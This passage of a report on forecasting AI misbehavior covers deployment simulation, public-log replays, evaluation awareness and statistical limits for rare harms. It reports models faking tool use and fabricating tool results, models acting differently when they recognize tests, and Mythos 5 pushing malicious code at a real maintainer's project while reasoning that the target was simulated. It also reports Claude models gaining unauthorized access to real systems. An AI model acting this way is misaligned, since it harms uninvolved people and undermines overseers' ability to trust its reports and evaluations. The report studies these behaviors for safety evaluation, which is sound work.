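| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The registered test scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome:

score = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

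Each forecast was scored against the share of production replies that showed the behavior, and lower scores are better. Simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

This average depends heavily on a few common behaviors, because the same proportional error affects it more for a behavior that occurs 300 times in 100,000 replies than for one that occurs three times. Simulation did better than the baseline on invented tool results but lost that advantage on fabricated facts. Its average would have been better than the baseline's if we had excluded fabricated facts, and much worse if we had excluded invented tool results. With 20 categories from a single release, we can't say that either method is generally more accurate.

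The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, over 60 combinations of category and release. Much of that correlation arises because some behaviors are a hundred times as common as others, a difference that also appears in the previous model's rates. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both, but the largest error is a factor of 21 for simulation and about 5 for GPT-5.2's rates.

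OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's own summary, emphasizes the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the new rates better than the previous model's rates did in eight of these 11 categories, but in only three of the other nine. Comparing only the changed categories favors simulation because it leaves out every case in which assuming no change worked well, and a developer doesn't know before release which cases those will be.

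Still, a developer who assumes that behavior won't change will never get a warning when it does. GPT-5.4 invented or misstated tool results three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. For a release decision, one such warning may matter more than slightly better accuracy in the categories that stay the same. But the simulation can also give false reassurance, as it did with calculator hacking.

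### Changes to the forecasts

The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

After looking at the outcomes, the team found two mistakes. It had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. It had also miscalculated the Challenging Prompts forecasts, and correcting this improved them. Both mistakes had favored simulation. The table gives the p-value for each comparison at each stage.

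| Forecasts | Simulation against the previous model's rates | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registered March 6 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered April 20 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The mistyped rate accounts for the entire change in the first column between April 20 and the final version. The p-value in the second column assumes that chance alone decided which method did better in each category. Of the 512 possible patterns across nine categories, 24 favor simulation at least as strongly as the observed one, which gives 4.7%, just under the usual threshold of 5%. Williams and colleagues write that this result should not count as confirmatory because they made the last corrections after seeing the outcomes.

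The only forecasts made entirely before release did not clearly beat either alternative. Making the simulation more realistic helped on average, but not in every category. For harassment, the March system card forecast a rate of 46.6 per 100,000 and the April forecast was 36.5, but the actual rate was 63.4. OpenAI had expected production rates to be lower than the card's forecasts because ChatGPT has safety filters that the simulation left out.

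### Why the forecasts missed

A forecast can be wrong because users send different messages to the new model, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate the two, the team also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, after its release. The ratio of forecast to actual rate then splits into two parts:

forecast / actual rate = (forecast from GPT-5.2's traffic / rate in replay of GPT-5.4's traffic) × (rate in replay of GPT-5.4's traffic / actual rate)

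The first part compares two replays by the same model in the same test environment, so only the traffic differs. The second compares a replay with real use on the same kind of traffic, so the difference comes mostly from the test environment. The two parts can offset each other, for example if the new traffic leads to more misbehavior but the replay produces more of it than real use does.

The test environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect one, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging for the method because engineers can improve a test environment, but they can't control what users will ask. However, the two models came out only three months apart and served similar purposes. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence that forecasts would hold up after a sudden change in a model's abilities.

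The error by a factor of 21 was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. This behavior began with GPT-5.1, and in hindsight an automated search through simulated replies would have found it before that release. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000, but it rose to 35.2. Changes in traffic explain a factor of 2.5 at most, so the test environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The team suspects that its large errors arose mainly because it generated replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT users. It has since removed this difference.

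Actual misbehavior rates also varied from week to week while the same model was in use. For a typical category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. The change between models was larger only for the categories that changed most. OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings in the meantime, so some of the weekly variation may come from those changes and not from users. GPT-5.4's actual rates come from the second and third weeks after its release, and the forecasts might have looked somewhat more or less accurate in other weeks. The team concluded that it should probably have based its forecasts on only the most recent conversations instead of a longer period.

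### Later forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) instead reports forecasts as a comparison between simulations of the new model and the old one, so that any error common to both cancels out. For GPT-5.4, this method would have improved the forecast for hate. The simulated rate rose from 14.3 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 25.1 with GPT-5.4. Increasing GPT-5.2's actual rate by the same proportion gives 31.2, which is closer to the actual 39.0 than the direct forecast of 25.1. But for non-violent wrongdoing, the same calculation moves the forecast from 12.0 to 8.0, further from the actual rate of 11.4, evidently because the error was not the same for both models.

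For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, the simulation predicted disallowed sexual content in 0.07% of replies, up 40% from 0.05% with GPT-5.5. On Challenging Prompts, Sol did slightly better than GPT-5.5 in this category. The simulation also predicted about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health. OpenAI tested each category at the 10% significance level without adjusting for the number of categories, so with ten categories, one false alarm would be normal.

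OpenAI reports that replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5 reproduced its production rates with a median error of a factor of 1.2. This shows that the test environment works well for a typical category, but it doesn't test a forecast, because neither the model nor the traffic changed. OpenAI couldn't fairly check the forecasts it made for GPT-5.5 in April because it had changed the simulation too much since then. So GPT-5.4 is still the only release with published forecasts that OpenAI made blind and later checked. OpenAI has continued to use the method, including on internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

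In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the shift of attention from challenging prompts to production traffic, arguing that it doesn't much matter if someone can trick a model into hateful statements as long as they are rare in practice. That is a good reason to prefer simulation when testing for hateful statements, but a weaker one when testing for help with weapons, where a single success could do great harm.

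### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's production traffic, but they can replay WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on 100,000 of its conversations. The behavior rates they measured differed from the production rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production traffic. If the true rate is 40 per 100,000, an average error would give an estimate of about 16 or 98 with WildChat, and about 23 or 70 with production traffic.

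This average is better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old, but some estimates were far off. In a companion analysis that also included GPT-5 and the older model o3, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. The estimates were much worse for behaviors tied to tools and long tasks, which WildChat mostly lacks.

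WildChat was less useful for comparing models from the same series. WildChat results correctly predicted which of two GPT-5-series models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked their five models within each category, the rank correlation between WildChat and production averaged 0.57. Both results are too strong to be chance, but an auditor who relied on a single comparison would be wrong more than a third of the time.

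The log can reveal faults that didn't exist when its users wrote their messages. Calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1's replies to WildChat prompts about as often as in the model's real use. This makes sense because the fault lies in how the new model answers, and users in 2023 could also ask questions that need arithmetic.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, and some of OpenAI's categories depend on it. A judge may need the reasoning to tell whether a model knew its claim was false. Without the reasoning, the average error for the deception categories increased from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger set of models, the error increased most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

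### Agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without being given a list of categories. They compared the resulting ranking of the models with scores from the auditing tool Petri. They took these scores from a January 2026 post by Jan Leike and had to infer some of the models' names from their release dates.

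Eleven models appeared in both the WildChat and Petri rankings, and their order was nearly identical (rank correlation 0.973). Of the 55 pairs of models, 53 were in the same order. This is surprising because WildChat's prompts are mostly everyday requests, while a model writes Petri's scenarios to draw out serious misbehavior.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. One is that WildChat measures a general tendency to behave safely, which also governs what a model does when the stakes are high. In that case, tests on ordinary prompts could help predict behavior in rare and dangerous situations. The more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults, such as making things up, complying too readily or refusing badly. Both tests would then measure general quality, and neither ranking would be of much use for predicting high-stakes behavior. Sheahan and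 Carroll don't know which explanation is right. Comparing WildChat with only the Petri scenarios about sabotage, for example, would help to decide.

Another, simpler explanation may be that newer models generally do better on both tests, which would make the rankings agree whatever each test measures. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their reading scores for a similar reason, since both increase with age. Comparing models released at about the same time would remove most of this effect.

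The judge is another weak point, since an OpenAI model may favor the style and policies of other OpenAI models. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge, only five of 105 pairs changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out a shared bias. The agreement is also between two tests, and nobody has compared either ranking with how often the other companies' models misbehave in production.

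### Do comparisons carry over better than rates?

OpenAI's data partly support the claim, often made by evaluators, that a test's absolute numbers mean little but its comparisons can be trusted. The rates on Challenging Prompts were off by factors of 61 to more than 1,200 as estimates for production. The direction of change was more reliable, but it was right in only 16 of 27 cases (59%).

A comparison between two models on a test holds in production if the test exaggerates both models' rates by about the same factor. For hate, GPT-5's rate on Challenging Prompts was about 1,000 times its production rate, while GPT-5.4's was 146 times. Because the factor shrank to a seventh, the test rate halved even though the production rate more than tripled. Developers can cause such a shift unintentionally by training new models to handle the kinds of conversation that a test of past failures contains.

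Large differences between models are safer to rely on than small ones. A test with 50 jailbreak prompts from the LMSYS log ranked five models almost correctly, but the worst model's replies were flagged on the website at 19 times the rate of the best model's. Results from Petri and WildChat likewise agreed for models from different companies. Successive models from one company tend to be more alike, and WildChat's rankings of those models were right less than two thirds of the time.

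Deployment simulation is more reliable for comparisons because its exaggeration factor is usually close to one. Even so, it predicted the direction of small changes no better than chance, so a simulated 10% rise in misbehavior is weak evidence that the rate will rise after release. A tripling is worth taking seriously, but the developer should first run the old model through the same simulation to check whether the test environment caused the increase.

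### Political bias on a test and in use

OpenAI measured another behavior, political bias, both on a written test and in production. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic. One version is neutral, two lean slightly to the left or right, and two are emotionally charged. A judge scores each response from 0 (no bias) to 1, looking for signs such as one-sided coverage or the model presenting political opinions as its own.

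The older models GPT-4o and o3 had bias scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias was low on neutral and slightly slanted questions and moderate on charged ones. When OpenAI applied the same method to a sample of production traffic, it estimated that less than 0.01% of responses showed any sign of bias.

The 0.107 figure is an average severity and the 0.01% figure is a share of responses, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that the test exaggerates bias a thousandfold. OpenAI attributes the low rate in production both to the rarity of politically slanted questions and to the models' resistance to bias. Charged questions make up two fifths of the test, but OpenAI says typical use looks more like the neutral and slightly slanted questions.

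The production figure also depends on its denominator, which is all ChatGPT responses, including recipes and computer code, where political bias hardly ever arises. If 2% of messages were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 0.5% of the political ones. Someone who asks ChatGPT about immigration would want to know the rate among political responses, which OpenAI didn't publish. The published figure is the right one for a claim about how much political bias ChatGPT produces overall, provided that the judge detects bias as well in everyday conversations as in test questions.

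### Medical advice with and without a person

So far, the behavior discussed has been the model's reply. In a randomized study in *Nature Medicine* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues looked at what people did with the replies. According to *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024, since revised), 1,298 members of the public, some of them using one of three language models, worked through ten medical scenarios. They had to identify relevant conditions and decide what kind of care to seek.

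The models did well when they handled the medical scenarios alone. Models like GPT-4o also get nearly perfect results on tests of medical knowledge, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* But participants who used a model chose the right kind of care no more often than the control group and did worse at identifying relevant conditions.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes made misleading or incorrect statements. Participants also had trouble using the models' suggestions. The researchers concluded that existing benchmarks and simulated interactions fail to predict such problems. A worried person may leave out an important symptom that a test question would usually include.

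A model that performs well alone may not help its users, even if they have medical training. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, summarized in *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, 50 physicians reasoned about diagnoses with or without a language model. Access to the model didn't significantly improve their reasoning over conventional resources, although the model alone performed strongly.

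Replaying real conversations would solve part of the problem, because they contain the incomplete descriptions that patients type. A developer could then measure how often a model asks for the missing symptom. But a replay ends with the model's reply, so it can't show whether the person goes to the hospital. The randomized study also doesn't establish how often chatbots mislead patients in real life, because its participants worked from invented cases. A person with real symptoms knows more about them than any scenario contains, but may also be too frightened to describe them well.

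## What if the model can tell test prompts from real ones?

Suppose a model flatters users in 1% of its responses to prompts that look like a test and in 5% of its responses to all other prompts. If every prompt in an evaluation looks like a test, the evaluator will measure about 1%. But if 95% of users' messages don't look like a test, the true rate is 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 5%, or 4.8%. In survey terms, the two kinds of prompt are separate strata, and the evaluation samples only one of them, so weighting its prompts by topic, length or language won't correct the estimate.

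If a model can tell test prompts from real ones, the evaluation has a form of coverage error that is harder to spot than most. An evaluator can see whether a prompt is in Portuguese, but not whether a model will recognize it as a test. Recognition also depends on the model, so a model may recognize test prompts that its predecessor did not.

A model can tell a test from real use only by its input, so given exactly the same text and tools, it is equally likely to misbehave in both. Any difference in behavior must therefore come from features that distinguish test prompts from real ones, which an evaluator can look for and try to remove.

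### Three meanings of evaluation awareness

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in three ways that are easy to confuse. They can show a model a finished transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. They can search the model's replies and reasoning for unprompted remarks about being in a test. Or they can check whether the model acts differently on prompts it identifies as tests.

If a model can recognize test prompts, this biases the measured rate of a behavior only if the model behaves differently as a result. It may not, just as a student can recognize an exam and still do the sums as they would at home. A model may also change its behavior without mentioning tests.

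### GPT-5.2 on tests and real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* measured how often GPT-5.2 could identify tests and how often it mentioned them unprompted. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each transcript as real traffic or an evaluation. One monitor searched the original model's reasoning for signs that it thought it was in an alignment test, and another looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about the oversight process.

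| Source of the transcripts | Detector answered "evaluation" | Unprompted mention of an alignment test | Metagaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |
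| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.9% |

Scheming means covertly pursuing a goal the developer doesn't want, and reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. The detector identified every transcript from the reward-hacking tests as an evaluation, but the model mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of them, so counting such remarks alone would greatly understate how recognizable these tests are. The zeros for the ability tests are less surprising, because the monitor looked only for mentions of alignment tests.

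The detector relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called solution.py. It did almost as well on the two private tests, so its accuracy can't come mainly from familiarity with published questions. The real conversations it misclassified were largely ones where people were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

Weighting can't make up for tests that are this easy to recognize. Only about four of the 809 MonorepoBench transcripts passed for real traffic. To match the mix in production, those four would need 95% of the total weight, which would reduce the effective sample size to between four and five.

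On all three measures, simulated deployment was within a factor of 2.6 of real conversations. This is good evidence that replaying users' messages removes most of the visible cues. But this was the easiest case, because GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier replies in the conversations it continued. In a forecast for a new model, its predecessor wrote those replies, and the new model might detect the difference in style.

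### Recognizing a format

Needham and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test on 37 open models, using 500 chat conversations from the earlier study. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Twenty-four models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for the humans in the earlier study.

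Even these moderate scores may not show that the models recognized a test. Evaluations usually look like benchmarks and users' messages usually look like chat, so a model can score well by judging format alone. To separate format from context, Nayan and colleagues also used 5,733 prompts published by Devbunova in 2026, which include evaluation prompts in a casual style and real-use prompts in a benchmark format.

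The best score on this set was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing. Both models correctly identified more than 90% of the evaluation prompts in benchmark format but got almost all of the real-use prompts in that format wrong, because they were detecting the benchmark format regardless of the prompt's purpose.

GPT-5.2's mistakes about school assignments suggest that it also relies on format, although it is much more capable than these models and may notice other things too. Which explanation is right makes no difference to a behavior rate. If a model is more careful with anything that looks like an exam, an exam-style test will overstate how careful it is, even if the model has no notion of a test. The explanation does matter for fixing the test, because a test's format is much easier to change than its purpose.

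### Does behavior change?

Nayan and colleagues gave one small model, a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, 2,587 tasks, each presented once as real and once as hypothetical. The model refused outright 16.5% of the time when tasks were presented as real and 10.7% when they were presented as hypothetical. But clear compliance hardly changed, at 11.2% and 11.4%, because most of the refusals that disappeared became ambiguous responses.

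They also ran 200 harmful requests from HarmBench on 35 models, adding different statements about the situation. Without an added statement, the models complied with 18.0% of requests on average. Telling them that a grader would assess the response reduced this to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real reduced it to 12.2%. Calling the situation hypothetical made almost no difference on average, but it increased compliance by 30 percentage points in Qwen2 7B.

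Nayan and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores overstate how safely models will behave in use. Mentioning a grader made the models more careful, which fits that conclusion, but saying that the situation was real made them slightly more careful still, which doesn't. Perhaps any sentence that raises the stakes makes these models more cautious.

The result also depended on the judge. A language model judge found significant effects in 21 of 140 combinations of model and statement, while a keyword search found them in one. Only one of 15 correlations between the study's measures of awareness was significant, so a model's score on one measure does little to predict its scores on the others.

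### A replay of a real incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access. The model tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had treated the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise.

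If that belief had caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI by resuming the task in a simulated environment. The model worked from a summary of its earlier progress, and the researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. They separately asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

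After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every sample. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to three of 25 samples (12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 31%). Five other models also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

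So the model's answer to a direct question didn't predict its actions well, and a belief that the target was simulated doesn't seem to explain the misconduct. The replay can't settle this completely because it was also a simulation. If something else in the environment looked fake, Mythos 5 may have discounted the added evidence. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognized simulations too often.

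### Why newer models scored better

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an out-of-scope target in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs without being asked, although it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterward. The newer Anthropic models raised the possibility much more often.

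The researchers therefore can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

Awareness could explain the whole fall in the attack rate only if Mythos 5.1 recognized almost every scenario as a test. Suppose it would still attack in 60% of the scenarios it doesn't recognize and never attacks in the others. It would then have to recognize 99.5% of all the scenarios to reach an overall rate of 0.3%. That is a demanding condition, but GPT-5.2's detector met it on most of OpenAI's tests. If Mythos 5.1 recognized 90% of the scenarios, awareness would reduce the rate only to 6%, and something else would have to explain the rest of the fall.

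Awareness can also make a model look worse. A model that classifies its target as simulated may do things it wouldn't do to a real person. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but it wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its attack rate in real use could be lower.

A model's statement that its target is simulated is part of its response and may be a product of the misconduct, which is a reason not to discard the runs that contain such statements. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated, but never for believing that the maintainer was real. They call this "motivated reasoning."

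Suppose 20 of 100 runs contain misconduct, and the model says the target is simulated in 15 of those 20 and in 10 of the other 80. Discarding those 25 runs leaves 5 cases of misconduct in 75 runs, so the measured rate falls from 20% to 6.7%. The researchers advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated.

Models can also mistake real use for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. They had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Misconduct that occurs only when a model believes it is in a test can therefore still do damage.

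### Suspicion of testing in Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 tried to identify when the model's awareness of being tested affected its behavior. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated audits. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice.

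Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema criticizes the assessment's wording as confusing and objects that it gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behavior.

The missing estimate matters a great deal. Suppose 1% of the audit transcripts contain misconduct, all of it in the 57% where awareness played no part. Without any suspicion, the misconduct rate would have been 1.75% if the model had misbehaved equally often in the other 43%, and 44% if it had misbehaved in all of them. But if all the misconduct was instead in the 43%, and occurred only because the model took the situation for fiction, the rate without suspicion would have been zero.

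Reading internal activity is useful because a model's words don't always reveal its suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic wrote that evaluation awareness in the earlier Mythos 5 was significant and "not always verbalized." The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

### What more realistic prompts can repair

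Using realistic prompts can remove cues in the format that reveal a test, and OpenAI's replayed conversations show that this works well for ordinary chat. Rewriting existing test prompts is less reliable. When Nayan and colleagues paraphrased questions that ask a model whether it is under its developer's oversight, 13 of 36 models became significantly less accurate, but some others improved, so a rewrite that hides a test from one model may make it more obvious to another.

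A model that can no longer identify a test when asked may still carry that information internally. Nayan and colleagues examined the internal activity of small models and found that simple classifiers could use it to separate test prompts from real ones almost perfectly (above 0.98 on the same scale), even after rewrites had pushed the models' own answers below chance. Artificially changing this internal signal altered behavior on three tasks, while random changes did not, so the signal can affect what at least small models do.

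More realistic wording can't make a test prompt pass as real if the situation it describes hardly ever occurs in real use. For example, a model that finds an easy way to disable its own monitoring has reason to suspect a test, whatever the prompt's format. Replaying real traffic doesn't help much either, because it contains few such situations.

Evaluators also should not make dangerous tests fully real. AISI's July evaluation used the actual internet, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. Evaluators have to simulate the targets of such actions, and the model may detect the simulation.

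If cues remain, an evaluator can try to measure their effect by running the same tasks with and without them. If misconduct is 2 percentage points lower with the cues, and 95% of real use lacks them, a test in which every prompt has them understates the rate in real use by about 1.9 points. This works for cues that the evaluator can remove, such as an exam format. Telling the model that it is being tested is a weaker check, since a model may respond differently when told this than when it infers it from cues.

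## What can be said about behaviors too rare to appear in a test?

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that a complication can still happen even if it hasn't occurred in a series of operations. Likewise, a model that passes every prompt in a test may still sometimes fail. Evaluators can calculate how high the true failure rate could be, and some newer methods estimate rates far too low for a test of ordinary size to detect.

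### What a clean result rules out

If a model misbehaves on each prompt independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If none of n trials produces an event, the event's rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Kaur traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *The First Positive* reports that it agrees with the exact calculation to the nearest percentage point when n is above 30. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can therefore rule out a death rate above about 3%. Similarly, an evaluator who sees no harm in 520 prompts can rule out a rate above about 0.57%, or one in 174.

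A model can easily pass a 520-prompt test and still give harmful responses fairly often. If its true rate is one in 1,000, there is a 59% chance that the test will produce no harmful responses. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. If the rate is one in 10,000, even a test with 10,000 prompts has a 37% chance of producing none.

The upper limit is also not an estimate of the rate. *The First Positive* describes a medical test with no false positives in 13,000 cases. If the false-positive rate is at its upper limit, 1.7% of positive results are correct, but if the rate is zero, all of them are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit out of caution can backfire when the number is used in further calculations.

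For example, a developer may know from long experience that an old model fails on 0.5% of prompts, while a new one has passed 300 prompts without a failure. The upper limit on the new model's failure rate is 1%, so a developer who treats that limit as the actual rate will keep the old model. But a model with a 0.5% failure rate would pass all 300 prompts only 22% of the time, so the result favors the new model, if anything. The paper recommends combining the test result with a prior probability distribution that represents everything else known about the rate. The answer then depends on the prior, which a developer and its critics may disagree about.

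The limit holds only for the population of prompts the evaluator sampled. Suppose one message in 100,000 asks for help with a weapon. If 520 random messages produce no such help, the evaluator can conclude that the model helps with weapons in at most 0.57% of messages. This limit is no use here, because even a model that agreed to every such request would help with weapons in only 0.001% of messages.

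Sampling 520 of the weapons requests themselves is much more informative. If the model refuses them all, it helps with at most 0.57% of such requests, and therefore in at most about six of every 100 million messages. But these limits hold only if the 520 are a random sample of the weapons requests users make. If they come from AdvBench, the 0.57% limit applies to the kind of request that an uncensored chatbot writes.

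### When a clean result is strong evidence

Kaur's July 2026 paper asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. It compares two hypotheses: an unsafe model has a harm rate of p, and an acceptable one has a lower rate, rp. With r = 0.5, the acceptable model is harmful half as often. A clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by:

[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts and p = 1%, this is 0.073, so the odds fall by a factor of almost 14. With p = 0.1%, it is 0.77, and the odds fall by a factor of only 1.3. Passing the test is weaker evidence of safety when the harm is rarer, because an unsafe model is more likely to pass too.

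An evaluator can turn this around and ask how rare a harm can be before no affordable test is informative. If N is the largest number of prompts the evaluator can run, and τ is the factor by which a clean result must multiply the odds, the boundary is:

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

Kaur sets N at 100,000 and r at 0.5. With these values, the odds halve (τ = 0.5) only if the harm rate is above about one in 72,000, and fall tenfold (τ = 0.1) only if it is above about one in 22,000. The table gives the number of clean prompts needed for a tenfold reduction.

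| Harm rate of the unsafe model | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts needed without a failure | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |

The largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's review has 2,100 prompts. Existing tests can therefore give strong evidence about harms that occur 1% of the time, but not about harms ten times rarer. For harms that rare, Kaur wants the field to stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

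The boundary depends on how many prompts evaluators think are worth running. OpenAI's automated judge checked about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's replies, and with N at that level, the boundary for a tenfold reduction falls to about one in 150,000. But lowering the boundary by another factor of ten takes ten times as many prompts, so running more prompts doesn't help much with harms that occur once in a billion replies.

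The same reasoning determines how much a single failure should count. If an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts, one failure in 520 raises the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 1.5, slightly more than the factor by which a clean result would lower them. If an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts, one failure lowers the odds by a factor of almost seven, because an unsafe model would have failed about five times. These calculations concern only the failure rate. One harmful response that others can reproduce proves that the model can produce it, however many prompts the model passed.

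All of these figures assume that the prompts are approximately independent trials. Prompts that share a template provide less information than independent ones (the design effect), and the loss can be much larger if the model recognizes the test. If it decides at the start to behave well, every response reflects that one decision. Kaur argues that the responses together can then contain no more information about the model's safety than the decision does. In that case, 100,000 clean responses might provide little more evidence of safety than one.

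An adaptive red-team campaign also counts as one trial, because the attacker writes each prompt in response to earlier failures. The prompts aren't independent, so (1 − p)ⁿ doesn't apply to them.

One such trial can still provide a lot of evidence. Suppose a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts when the unsafe rate is 0.1%.

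### A threshold for new kinds of misbehavior

A developer also wants to know about kinds of misbehavior that nobody has thought to test for. Before looking at GPT-5.4's production traffic, the team behind *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* registered the hypothesis that no new kind would occur there at or above a certain rate. It calculated that rate as follows:

1. The audit covers about 700,000 replies.
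2. The team assumes that the audit will find any new kind of misbehavior that appears at least ten times.
3. It also assumes that there are at most ten new kinds. To keep the chance of missing any of them at 5% or less, it allows a 0.5% chance of missing each one.
4. The threshold is the rate at which a kind of misbehavior has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. This happens when the expected number of appearances is 20, so the threshold is 20 / 700,000, or about 0.003%.

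The rule of three would have given a threshold of 3 / 700,000, or 0.0004%. The registered threshold is almost seven times higher because the audit needs ten examples instead of one and has to allow for ten kinds of misbehavior.

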